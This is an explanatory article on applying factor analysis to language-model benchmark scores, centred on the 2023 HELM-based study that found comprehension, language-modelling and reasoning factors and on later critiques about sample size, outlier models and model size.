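# Factor analysis of language-model abilities: the 2023 HELM study and its successors

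## How factor analysis infers abilities from benchmark scores

Factor analysis is a statistical method for explaining the correlations among many measured variables by a smaller number of unmeasured ones, called factors. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century to study human intelligence, using people's results on a battery of tests to infer a few apparent underlying abilities. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied the method to the scores of 29 large language models on 27 tasks. They extracted three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Whether those names fit, and whether models differ on several abilities or mostly on one, depends a good deal on how the method works.

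The scores came from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a benchmark built at Stanford University. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) ran 30 models from 12 organisations on 42 test scenarios, including question answering, news summarisation and mathematics problems, and gave every model the same prompts. Before HELM, the average model had published scores on only 17.9% of the benchmark's core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. HELM raised the average to 96.0%. Factor analysis needs this overlap because researchers can correlate two tasks only if the same models have taken both. The Stanford team also put all the results online, with the prompts and the models' answers, so other researchers could analyse them without running a model. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, in force since June 1, 2026,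 the leaderboards stay online but receive no new evaluations.

A table of benchmark scores shows how well each model did but not why. Many HELM tasks are named after a format, such as question answering, which can draw on several abilities at once. A model may answer a question about a long passage incorrectly because it misunderstood the passage or because it made a faulty inference, and its score is the same in both cases. A single ranking would also hide that different models do well at different tasks. Liang and colleagues found that the models best at predicting the next piece of text, such as GPT-NeoX and BLOOM, did not lead on the core scenarios, where OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first.

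### The idea from human testing

Psychologists faced the same problem more than a century ago. Early testers had reported that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. This pattern, in which all or nearly all the tests correlate positively with one another, is now called the positive manifold. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, concluded that the tests must share a common element, and he explained the pattern by a single general factor, later written g. Exploratory factor analysis began as a way of extracting that factor. Grieder and Steiner (2021), in *Algorithmic jingle jungle*, describe the factor as "a mathematical entity" that accounts for the correlations.

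A single factor doesn't fully explain the pattern of correlations, since some tests correlate more closely with each other than with the rest. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory therefore divides human cognition into a modest number of broad abilities, including fluid intelligence (the capacity to solve complex new problems), reading and writing ability, and knowledge of particular domains. People who are strong in one tend to be strong in the others, though not always. According to *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), there is wide consensus that human abilities form a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top and more specific abilities beneath it.

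Researchers apply this method to AI by substituting language models for people and benchmark tasks for test items. This need not imply that models think as people do. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, call the analogy "mathematical (rather than cognitive)" because the method requires only a table of scores with enough variation.

### The equation and a worked example

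Suppose there are p tasks and k factors, with k smaller than p. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the basic model as

x = Lf + e

- x is the list of p scores that one language model obtained, one for each task.
- f is the list of that model's k factor scores, its positions on the unobserved factors.
- L is a table with p rows and k columns. Each entry is a loading, the weight that links one factor to one task.
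- e is a list of p errors, one for each task: whatever in the score the factors do not account for.

The loadings in L are the same for every language model, while x, f and e vary between models. A model's score on a task is the sum of its factor scores, each multiplied by the task's loading on that factor, plus an error.

Analysts usually rescale each task's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and give the factors the same scale. They also assume that the errors are unrelated to the factors and to each other, so two tasks can correlate only through the factors. If two tasks load 0.9 and 0.8 on one factor, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If they load instead on two different factors that correlate 0.5, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36.

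The first task's loading also gives the share of its variance that comes from the factor: 0.9 squared, or 0.81. This share is the task's communality. The remaining 0.19 is its uniqueness, which mixes random error with anything peculiar to that task. (With several uncorrelated factors, the communality is the sum of the task's squared loadings.) For all tasks at once, the same arithmetic reads

R = LΦLᵀ + Ψ

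where R is the table of correlations between tasks, Lᵀ is L with its rows and columns exchanged, Φ holds the correlations between factors, and Ψ has the uniquenesses on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The analyst has only the correlation matrix R and must work backwards to the loadings. A single correlation of 0.72 doesn't determine the two tasks' loadings, because many pairs of numbers multiply to 0.72. Suppose a third task correlates 0.63 with the first and 0.56 with the second. If one factor lies behind all three, the first task's squared loading must be 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, so its loading is 0.9, and the other two are 0.8 and 0.7. A fourth task makes the model testable, because four loadings must then reproduce six correlations. Real data never fit exactly, so one common procedure, principal axis factoring, looks for the loadings and uniquenesses that minimize the squared differences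 between the observed and reproduced correlations.

The analyst can then estimate each model's position on the factor from the loadings. A standard method is regression, which gives more weight to tasks with higher loadings. In the two-task example, the weights are about 0.67 for the task that loads 0.9 and 0.32 for the task that loads 0.8. A model one standard deviation above average on both tasks gets a factor score of about 0.99. This score is an estimate because no one can observe a model's true position on a factor.

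### The choices an analyst makes

The equation does not determine the number of factors. Most rules for choosing it start from the eigenvalues of the correlation table, which measure how much variance lies along each independent direction in the data. The eigenvalues add up to the number of tasks, so an eigenvalue of 1 is one task's worth of variance. For two tasks with a correlation of 0.72, the eigenvalues are 1.72 and 0.28.

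The simplest rule for choosing how many factors to keep is to retain every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. Van der Eijk and Rose (2015) report in *Risky Business* that this rule remains the most common choice in social research, although methodologists almost unanimously reject it. An alternative is the scree plot, a graph of the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. The analyst looks for a bend in the line and keeps the factors before it, but judging where the line bends can be subjective. In parallel analysis, a computer generates random tables with as many cases and variables as the real one, and the analyst keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed those from the random tables. The Hull method, which Burnell and colleagues relied on, weighs how well each solution fits against how many parameters it needs.

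These rules can disagree on the same data. In *Psychometric evaluation of the Bangla-Translated Rotter's Internal-External Scale through classical test theory*, a study of a psychological questionnaire, parallel analysis and the scree plot both indicated two factors, while the Hull method indicated one. The rules are also more likely to find too many factors than too few. Van der Eijk and Rose simulated 2,400 data sets, each generated from a single underlying dimension, and found that the eigenvalue rule very often produced too many factors. Parallel analysis did so less often, though the risk stayed high in some common conditions. They simulated survey answers on five-point scales, so the error rates do not carry over directly to benchmark accuracies, but an extra factor in benchmark data may likewise not be a real ability.

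Once the number of factors is settled, the next step is to choose a rotation, because infinitely many loading tables reproduce the correlations equally well. For example, suppose two tasks are uncorrelated, and the first loads 0.8 on factor A and 0 on factor B, while the second loads 0 on A and 0.8 on B. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the first task loads 0.57 on both new factors, and the second loads 0.57 on one and −0.57 on the other. The predicted correlation is still zero and both communalities are still 0.64, so no amount of data on these tasks could favour one table over the other.

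Analysts therefore choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret. They look for what psychologists call simple structure, in which each task loads substantially on only one factor. The rotation can be orthogonal, which keeps the factors uncorrelated, or oblique, which lets them correlate. Grieder and Steiner agree with the general recommendation to use oblique rotation, reasoning that truly uncorrelated factors will come out uncorrelated anyway.

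When oblique factors correlate substantially, a more general factor may account for the correlation. For example, two factors would correlate at about 0.5 if each loaded about 0.71 on a general factor, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The same scores can then be described as two related abilities or as one general ability with two branches, so finding several factors does not by itself rule out a general one.

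Even the choice of software can affect the results. Grieder and Steiner ran nominally the same procedure in two popular statistics packages, R and SPSS, on 247 real data sets, and in 42% of them the packages assigned at least one variable to different factors.

The last choice is what to call the factors. Researchers usually name a factor after what the tasks with the highest loadings have in common. Burnell and colleagues call such interpretations "inherently somewhat subjective". Maimon and colleagues had two language models propose the names, partly to reduce personal bias, and point out that a label has no effect on the factor or on any score. Readers who see only the label "reasoning" can easily forget this.

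### Two neighbouring methods

The method described so far is exploratory factor analysis, in which the analyst estimates all the loadings from the data and uses them to group the tasks. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst specifies a structure beforehand by fixing particular loadings at zero. Someone who believes that summarisation has nothing to do with mathematical skill would set the loadings of the summarisation tasks on a mathematical factor to zero, then check whether the restricted model still reproduces the correlations. If it does not, that is evidence against the hypothesis. The exploratory method suits a field without an established theory, as this one was in 2023, but a grouping found in one data set still needs to be tested on another.

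Many studies of language models use principal component analysis (PCA), which is easy to confuse with factor analysis. Both methods reduce many scores to a few dimensions, but PCA summarises all the variance, including the part specific to a single task. Kearns shows that PCA, read as a factor model, is the same equation with e set to zero. Percentages of variance from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable. For the two tasks that correlate 0.72, the first principal component accounts for 86% of the total variance (1.72 out of 2), while a factor with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 accounts for 72.5%, the average of the two communalities.

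The error term matters for benchmarks because scores can depend heavily on how questions are presented. Liang and colleagues found that Meta's OPT model scored 79.1% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, when each candidate answer had its own prompt, and 30.2% when all the answers appeared together as in an exam. If an effect like this is peculiar to one task, factor analysis can assign it to that task's uniqueness, whereas PCA has no separate term for it. If many tasks share the format, the effect shows up in several columns of the table and can look like an ability under either method.

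### What the method cannot establish

Factor analysis infers abilities from differences between models' scores. A skill that every model in the sample has to the same degree produces no variance and therefore no factor, however important it is. For example, all the models performed fairly similarly on BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge in HELM. Rescaling gives their small differences the same spread as the larger differences on other tasks, but the analysis doesn't capture the grammatical competence they share.

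The factors also depend on which tasks the benchmark includes. A benchmark without creative writing cannot yield a factor for it, and several near-copies of one test may produce a factor of their own. The choice of models matters as much. Researchers who test people usually try to sample from a population that changes slowly. Kearns doubts that language models form such a population, because companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and new generations soon replace old ones. Many of the models in HELM are also the same design in different sizes, so 30 models provide less independent information than 30 unrelated test-takers would.

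Van der Eijk and Rose describe the factor model as causal because it treats the latent dimensions as the cause of the responses. The analyst assumes this, and a good fit does not prove it. Suppose larger models do better at everything because extra parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) help with each task separately. All the scores would then correlate positively, and the analysis would produce a strong general factor even though no single mechanism inside any model corresponded to it. Kearns argues that something close to this happens in practice, and that the factors researchers extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size.

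## The 2023 study: three factors from 29 models and 27 tasks

Burnell and colleagues published their analysis in June 2023, and Kearns describes it as the first latent factor model of language-model capabilities. They used only HELM's public scores.

### The models and the tasks

The 29 models range in size from a Cohere model with 410 million parameters to Microsoft and NVIDIA's TNLG v2, with 530 billion. The oldest are versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, which came out in 2020, and the newest include Cohere's Command models, then still in beta. The sample includes 23 of the 30 models that Liang and colleagues originally tested, plus six that were added to HELM later. Two of the seven omitted models specialise in writing code. For the other five, including Google's T5, the Stanford team could not get the probabilities that several tasks require. OpenAI and Cohere together supplied 17 of the 29 models.

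Burnell and colleagues started with 34 HELM tasks and kept 27, at least partly because some tasks lacked scores for some models. For instance, the 27 don't include HELM's programming tasks, which Liang and colleagues ran only on models already trained on code. HELM's two search tasks are also missing, and those had no usable scores for the sample's four models from the company AI21.

The first author, a cognitive scientist, labelled each task with the main ability it seemed to require, such as inductive reasoning, domain knowledge or comprehension. These labels don't affect the loadings in an exploratory analysis, but they help researchers interpret the factors.

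Most of the scores are accuracies or similar measures, for which higher is better. In the language-modelling tasks, a model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text. The score is the number of bits per byte needed to encode the text with those probabilities, so a lower score means better prediction. Burnell and colleagues must have reversed this scale, because in their results the language-modelling tasks correlate positively with nearly everything else.

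### The correlations

The 27 tasks form 351 pairs. The average correlation is 0.56, and only five pairs are negatively correlated. The lowest correlation, −0.25, is between IMDB, where models classify film reviews as positive or negative, and a set of logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

The correlations vary widely, as six of the tasks show. GSM8K and MATH contain math problems. HellaSwag tests common sense, and NarrativeQA contains questions about books and film scripts. ICE measures how well a model predicts text in national varieties of English, and TwitterAAE does the same for tweets.

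| | MATH | HellaSwag | NarrativeQA | ICE | TwitterAAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| MATH | | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| HellaSwag | | | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| NarrativeQA | | | | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| ICE | | | | | 0.92 |

The two mathematics tasks rank the models almost identically, as do the two text-prediction tasks, but a model's score on GSM8K is only weakly related to how well it predicts tweets. A single factor could not easily reproduce this table. If GSM8K and MATH both loaded about 0.98 on it, to account for their correlation of 0.96, TwitterAAE could load only about 0.2 or 0.3, which is too low to produce its correlation of 0.92 with ICE.

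### How the authors arrived at three factors

Burnell and colleagues began with a scree plot, which suggested three or four factors, and used the Hull method to decide between them. Navarro-Gonzalez and Lorenzo-Seva describe the method in their software manual. The analyst fits models with different numbers of factors and plots each model's fit against its degrees of freedom, which fall as the model gains parameters. The analyst then draws a boundary over the top of the points and keeps the number of factors at its elbow, beyond which extra factors improve the fit much less.

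For 27 tasks, a three-factor model has 273 degrees of freedom and a four-factor model has 249, so the fourth factor adds 24 free parameters. Burnell and colleagues measured fit as 1 minus the RMSEA, a standard index of how far a model's predicted correlations differ from the observed ones. By this measure, the fourth factor did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters, so they chose three factors.

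They then estimated the loadings by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed correlations most probable. They rotated the factors using oblimin, an oblique method.

The resulting factor model fitted somewhat poorly, and 29 language models is a small sample, so the researchers ran a second analysis with a Bayesian method. *Bayesian exploratory factor analysis* (Conti, Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues, 2014) presents the method, which was designed to determine together three things that analysts usually decide in turn: how many factors there are, which factor each measure belongs to, and how large the loadings are. According to Piatek's documentation for *BayesFM*, software that carries out the method, the program uses sampling to generate a long series of candidate solutions, in which those that agree better with the data and the starting assumptions appear more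 often. The share of solutions with three factors then estimates the probability that there are three factors.

Three was the most probable number of factors, and the loadings largely matched those from the first analysis. The clearest exception was the LSAT task, which had loaded moderately on the reasoning factor in the first analysis but belonged to no factor in this one. Its correlations with the other tasks are weak, never above 0.46.

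Burnell and colleagues saw this agreement as a reason to trust the findings. It shows that the result does not depend on one estimation method, but both analyses used the same 29 models and scores, so any peculiarity of the sample would affect both. The Bayesian method also allows each task at most one factor, so it would sort the tasks into distinct groups even if many of them drew on two abilities.

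### What the three factors contain

Burnell and colleagues named the first factor comprehension. Its highest loadings include 0.91 for XSUM, in which a model summarises a news article, and 0.88 for HellaSwag. Most of the question-answering tasks belong to this factor, along with summarisation and sentiment analysis. The researchers found it notable that tasks with such different formats seemed to rely on one ability.

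The group is still mixed. Kearns points out that its tasks carry several of the first author's labels: comprehension for XSUM, domain knowledge for HellaSwag, common-sense reasoning for a set of elementary science questions called OpenbookQA, and deductive reasoning for Dyck. In Dyck, a model has to close a string of nested brackets in the right order. Liang and colleagues included it to test reasoning with almost no language involved.

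The language-modelling factor is more uniform. TwitterAAE loads 1.00 on it and ICE 0.90. The other main tasks are The Pile, which measures how well a model predicts texts such as scientific papers and emails, and BLiMP, which checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one.

GSM8K loads 0.96 on the reasoning factor, and MATH loads 0.86. Artificial puzzles that require a model to find or apply an abstract rule also belong to this factor. So does BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes when it answers questions. The first author had labelled BBQ as inductive reasoning.

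Together the three factors account for about 82% of the variance in the scores. The published shares are 0.33 for the first factor, 0.31 for the second and 0.17 for the third. If the factors are numbered as in the rest of the paper, language modelling accounts for 0.31 and reasoning for 0.17, but based on the loadings, these two figures appear to be swapped.

A factor's share can be estimated by squaring its loadings, adding them up and dividing by the number of tasks. For the published loadings, this gives roughly 0.29 for comprehension, 0.15 for language modelling and 0.27 for reasoning. These estimates are a check on the paper, not results from it, and they are approximate because the factors correlate. For example, a task that loads 0.6 and 0.3 on two factors with a correlation of 0.5 has a communality of 0.63, but its squared loadings add up to only 0.45. They leave out the 0.18 that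 comes from the overlap between the factors. The gap between 0.15 and 0.31 is probably too wide to be explained by such overlap. Only four tasks load mainly on language modelling, and four of 27 tasks make up just 15% of the total variance.

The table of shares therefore seems to number the factors differently from the chart of loadings, and the 0.31 probably belongs to reasoning. If so, reasoning accounts for almost as much of the difference between models as comprehension does, and language modelling accounts for about half as much.

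### Which models scored highest

Burnell and colleagues also estimated each model's score on each factor, with 0 as the average and 1 about one standard deviation above it. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 were far ahead on reasoning, at 3.58 and 3.11. The next model, from Anthropic, scored 1.04, and 23 of the 29 models were slightly below average. The larger Cohere Command model led on comprehension with 1.40, followed by text-davinci-003 with 1.21.

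The models ranked quite differently on language modelling. GPT-NeoX came first with 1.22, GPT-J second with 1.11 and BLOOM third with 1.06, though all three were below average on both comprehension and reasoning. text-ada-001, a small OpenAI model, came last with −4.00.

### Size, instruction tuning and training length

The authors then correlated these scores with three properties of the models: the logarithm of their size, whether they had been instruction-tuned (trained further to follow instructions and answer questions), and the number of tokens (pieces of text) in their training data. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

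| Factor | Size (logarithm) | Instruction tuning | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 0.70 (0.46 to 0.85) | 0.23 (−0.13 to 0.54) | −0.02 (−0.47 to 0.44) |
| Language modelling | 0.49 (0.16 to 0.72) | −0.50 (−0.72 to −0.17) | 0.11 (−0.36 to 0.54) |
| Reasoning | 0.51 (0.19 to 0.73) | 0.44 (0.11 to 0.69) | 0.08 (−0.38 to 0.52) |

Larger models did better on all three factors. The authors also say that size matters more for comprehension than for the other two, but the evidence for this is weak. The intervals overlap widely, and a standard test for comparing two correlations from the same sample gives p-values of about 0.17 and 0.18, so differences this large could easily arise by chance.

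Some of the model sizes are also doubtful. Liang and colleagues give 0.35, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters for the GPT-3 models ada, babbage and curie, whereas Burnell and colleagues used 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion. Because ada and babbage scored very low on comprehension, using the smaller figures would probably make the correlation between comprehension and model size somewhat stronger.

The results for instruction tuning are firmer. Its correlations with language modelling and with reasoning have opposite signs, and neither interval includes zero. Burnell and colleagues consider this logical, because instruction tuning moves a model away from its original goal of predicting text and towards giving the answer a user wants.

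Not every model's scores fit the correlations. Those of Cohere's two instruction-tuned Command models do. They score 0.44 and 0.31 lower on language modelling than ordinary Cohere models of about the same size, and 0.51 and 0.12 higher on reasoning.

OpenAI's models do not follow this pattern. The tuned versions of ada, babbage and curie score 1.09 to 3.49 lower on language modelling than the GPT-3 models of the same name, but their reasoning scores are almost unchanged. Burnell and colleagues suggest that ada and babbage may be too small to tune without disrupting what they had already learned. With davinci, the largest of the four, the tuned text-davinci-002 scores 3.13 higher than the original on reasoning and 0.32 higher on language modelling. The OpenAI models thus contribute to both correlations, but none of these four pairs combines a marked gain in reasoning with a loss in language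 modelling. Models that share a name may also differ in ways other than tuning, so such pairs cannot isolate its effect.

The study found no clear relationship between the number of training tokens and any factor. The authors note that the models varied little in how long they had trained, which would hide any effect. The intervals are also wider than those for model size, by an amount that implies token data was available for only about 19 models. The result is therefore not evidence that the amount of training text is unimportant.

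### What the authors concluded

They mainly concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic", since models differ along several dimensions. They were also struck that only three factors explained so much of the variance across such varied tasks, and suggested that language models might share a common cognitive structure. If so, researchers could learn much about future models by studying present ones.

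Burnell and colleagues also concluded that if a few abilities explain most of the differences between models, a small number of well-chosen tasks could replace dozens. This could save considerable money and computing time. Liang and colleagues spent $10,926 to run the full benchmark on AI21's largest model, and used 4,200 hours of time on GPUs, the chips that run these models, to test BLOOM. Burnell and colleagues hoped that estimates of the three abilities would also predict how a model performs on tasks it has never taken, provided someone knows which abilities those tasks require, but they did not test this.

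The study also concluded that a change to a model, such as instruction tuning, may improve one ability and impair another. The correlations are consistent with this, but they come from comparing different models at one point in time. Testing the claim would require measuring the same model before and after tuning. The study proposed something similar, altering models in controlled ways and running each version on the same benchmark, though mainly to enlarge the sample.

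The researchers named the small number of models as a limitation and called for a replication with more. Some tasks did not fit neatly under comprehension or reasoning, so they wanted further work to confirm what the factors mean. They also acknowledged that many HELM tasks had not been designed to isolate a particular ability, and recommended that future benchmarks include tasks that are. They offered a more modest reading of their result, that HELM's tasks may measure only three abilities even though its designers set out to test a variety.

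## Do the three factors measure three abilities?

A factor is a pattern in scores, and it can count as an ability only if it meets several conditions. The sample must be large enough to show the pattern reliably, and the pattern should not depend on a few unusual models. The factor's name must match what its tasks have in common. No simpler property of the models, such as their size, should explain the pattern equally well.

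### Is the sample large enough?

A three-factor model of 27 tasks has 105 free parameters: 81 loadings plus 27 uniquenesses, minus three values that are arbitrary because the factors can be rotated. Burnell and colleagues estimated them all from 29 language models. The correlations behind the estimates are also imprecise, since with 29 models a correlation of 0.56, the study's average, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.77. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which found a single factor in the scores of 156 models, treats a sample of more than 100 as a requirement for valid factor analysis.

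The published fit statistics are well short of the conventional thresholds, which Kearns lists.

| Index | What it measures | 2023 study | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI (comparative fit index) | Improvement over a model in which no tasks correlate; 1 is best | 0.70 | 0.90 or higher |
| TLI (Tucker-Lewis index) | The same improvement, with a penalty for extra parameters | 0.61 | 0.90 or higher |
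| RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) | Misfit per degree of freedom; 0 is best | 0.26 | 0.10 or lower |

Burnell and colleagues expected the poor fit because their sample was small. All three fit indices do tend to look worse in small samples, even when the model is correct. Kearns later fitted the same kind of model, with five factors, to data from 4,395 language models. The five-factor model met the usual thresholds for fit. Kearns attributes this to the larger sample, but the tasks also differed.

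So the poor fit neither refutes nor supports the three factors. It is also relevant to the number of factors, because the Hull method compared the candidate solutions by their RMSEA.

The 2023 study addresses its small sample mainly through a Bayesian analysis, and describes Bayesian methods as much more robust to small samples. These methods can give stable estimates from little data, but partly because their starting assumptions then carry more weight. This second analysis is also not a replication, which would need scores from other models.

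### How much depends on a few models?

The published factor scores can be used to calculate how much each model contributes to the spread along each factor. The scores on each factor average zero, so a model's share of the spread is its squared score divided by the sum of all the models' squared scores. The shares and correlations below were recalculated from the published scores and are not results from the paper.

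Two of the 29 models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, account for about 78% of the spread on reasoning, and text-ada-001 alone accounts for about 56% of the spread on language modelling. The spread on comprehension is less concentrated, but the five smallest models, by HELM's size figures, still account for about 61% of it.

Outliers like these can create a factor almost by themselves. Suppose two tasks have scores spread out like the reasoning scores, with the same two models far ahead, but are uncorrelated among the other 27 models. Their correlation across all 29 would still be about 0.84. Many of the reasoning tasks correlate at about that level, so the correlations alone do not show that these tasks are correlated among the other 27 models.

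The study's findings on instruction tuning depend on the same few models. The recalculated correlations are close to the published 0.44 and −0.50 when every model is included, but weaker without the outliers. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Factor | Models left out | Correlation with instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | None | 0.48 (0.14 to 0.72) |
| Reasoning | text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 | 0.21 (−0.18 to 0.55) |
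| Language modelling | None | −0.48 (−0.72 to −0.14) |
| Language modelling | text-ada-001 | −0.41 (−0.68 to −0.04) |
| Language modelling | text-ada-001 and text-babbage-001 | −0.29 (−0.60 to 0.10) |

The signs stay the same, but without two models in each case, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

The two outliers, both davinci models, really did score far higher on these tasks. Burnell and colleagues suggest this may be because they were the largest models in the sample with both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards responses that people prefer. If tuning improves reasoning only in very large models, then leaving out the largest tuned models removes the effect from the data. But two closely related models from one company are weak evidence for such a rule.

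The recalculation also keeps the original factor estimates. A proper test would refit the factors without the outliers, but the usual maximum-likelihood routines require more models than tasks, and dropping the two outliers leaves 27 models and 27 tasks. A refit would therefore have to drop some tasks too, or use another method.

### Do the names fit?

Burnell and colleagues found that correlations were generally strongest between tasks that the first author had labelled with the same ability. This is the right kind of evidence for the factors' names. Kearns describes the standard test in psychology, which is that measures of one ability should correlate with each other and less with measures of anything else.

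Some tasks load much more heavily on another factor than on the one that matches their label. In CivilComments, a model judges whether online comments are toxic. The first author labelled it a comprehension task, but it loads 0.83 on reasoning and only 0.11 on comprehension. It correlates at 0.89 with GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, but at only 0.33 with XSUM, a summarisation task also labelled as comprehension.

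TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, is a similar case. It is labelled as domain knowledge but loads 1.03 on the reasoning factor. (Loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate.) It correlates 0.92 with GSM8K and only 0.50 with WikiFact, another task labelled as domain knowledge.

The authors suggest that to do well on TruthfulQA or on BBQ, the test of social stereotypes, a model may have to work out the answer "in the moment" instead of relying on stored knowledge that could mislead it. That is plausible, but it is harder to see why detecting toxic comments should need the same skill as arithmetic.

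Meanwhile, two tasks that require step-by-step deduction load only weakly on the reasoning factor. The loading is 0.40 for bAbI, a set of short reasoning puzzles, and 0.28 for Dyck, a bracket-closing task. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the factor may mainly represent complex inductive reasoning, the ability to infer a general rule from examples. But GSM8K and MATH are among the tasks that load most clearly on it, and solving a mathematics problem does not usually depend on induction.

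The factor may instead reflect something else that the two davinci models did well, such as answering in the form a task required. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) later tested how training in such a skill affects other scores, in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*. They trained several models further on the instructions from IFEval, a test of whether models follow directions exactly. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B improved from 0.23 to 0.28 on hard mathematics problems but barely changed on BIG-Bench Hard, a broad set of reasoning tasks (0.54 to 0.55). A larger Qwen model also gained slightly in mathematics, but Meta's Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B did not. Jin and colleagues warn that a higher mathematics score may partly reflect better instruction-following.

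A shared metric is a more obvious rival explanation for the language-modelling factor. Three of its four main tasks (ICE, The Pile and TwitterAAE) are the only tasks in the study measured in bits per byte. Tasks can correlate simply because they share a metric, and these three correlate at 0.91 or above.

The fourth task, BLiMP, is scored by accuracy and still loads 0.80 on the factor, which is evidence against a purely technical explanation. But BLiMP scores also depend on the probabilities a model assigns to given sentences, not on text the model writes. The factor could therefore represent skill at modelling language, or partly reflect how well this scoring method suits a model.

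Factors may get harder to name as the set of tasks grows. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) applied PCA to 32 benchmarks, and the first five components explained about 97% of the variance. The fourth was closely tied to mathematics and coding, but the researchers could not assign clear topics to the components in general, as an earlier study with far fewer benchmarks had done. A few dimensions can summarise a table of scores very well without each corresponding to a nameable ability.

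### Are the factors model size in disguise?

Kearns suspects that the comprehension factor in the 2023 study is really a stand-in for model size. To test the general idea, Kearns used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, and analysed 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. Parallel analysis indicated five factors. (Kearns writes that Burnell and colleagues used parallel analysis too, but their paper reports no such step.)

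One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the five factors explained together, and it had the highest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks. It was also strongly related to model size, with the number of parameters accounting for about 47% of the variance between models on this factor (R² = 0.474).

Kearns also removed the effect of size from the scores directly, by fitting a curve for each subtask that predicts the score from the number of parameters, then correlating what was left over. The average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total variance. So even among models of the same size, those that do well on one task still tend to do well on others. Some of this may reflect scale in a wider sense, since a model can also improve by training on more text, which the parameter count does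 not capture.

Kearns's own proposal, the structured capabilities model, changes ordinary factor analysis in two ways. It lets model size influence the factors, and it applies a logistic transformation to the scores because accuracy has a floor, set by random guessing, and a ceiling of 100%. On a task with two possible answers, for example, a rise from 90% to 95% counts twice as much as a rise from 70% to 75%.

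With both changes, the dominant factor disappeared. The three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance, and Kearns concluded that the dominant factor had been illusory. But the transformation alone, without information about size, gave shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation had already split the factor, so this result does not show that the factor was size. The shares also do not show how many abilities there are, because rotation can move variance from one factor to another without changing the fit.

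Adding size improved the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which weigh fit against complexity, but made the CFI slightly worse, from 0.984 to 0.978.

Kearns then tested prediction by withholding one subtask at a time. He fitted each method to the lowest 80% of scores on that subtask and used it to predict the top 20%. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.156, against 1.473 for a method based on PCA. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.637).

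The same test included a method that used only model size. Its average error was 3.561, and it did worse than the structured model on all 19 subtasks. If the factors reflected only size, they should not have predicted so much better than size alone.

The 2023 figures are consistent with this. Squaring the published correlations shows that model size accounts for about half of the variance in comprehension and about a quarter of the variance in each of the other two factors. The correlation with comprehension does not come only from the five smallest models, since it is still about 0.6 without them.

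Model size seems to explain much of the correlation between the factors. The table compares the published correlations with ones recalculated while holding model size constant.

| Pair of factors | Published correlation | With size held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and language modelling | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Language modelling and reasoning | 0.22 | −0.04 |

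If all three factors measured model size, they would correlate strongly with each other. They don't, so size seems to be one common influence on three patterns that are otherwise mostly unrelated.

### Models with a common origin

Besides size, models can share a base model, meaning a model that has finished its initial training. Developers often train the same base model further in different ways. Two abilities may then appear related across a leaderboard only because some base models were better at both. Statisticians call such a hidden common cause a confounder.

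Jin and colleagues examined this problem using six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Across all the models, three principal components captured nearly all the variance. They then ran a separate PCA on the descendants of each of eight popular base models. For five of the eight, the three components spanned almost the same space, with distances of at most 0.03 on a scale where 0 means identical. The spaces for the other three, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, were 0.23 to 0.36 away from that group. Pooling all the models can therefore produce a structure that does not hold within each family.

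The team then looked for causal links among the abilities while controlling for the base model. In a data set of more than 1,500 models, they found a causal chain from general problem-solving through instruction-following to advanced mathematics. However, the final causal model covers only the four base models it fit best, and its factors match the benchmarks poorly for some other base models.

In a blog post with the same title, *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin and colleagues also report repeating the analysis with six base models. The instruction-following and mathematics factors kept their meaning, but the first factor changed from general problem-solving to a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction-following. Even with a large sample and a control for the base model, a factor's meaning could depend on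 which models were included.

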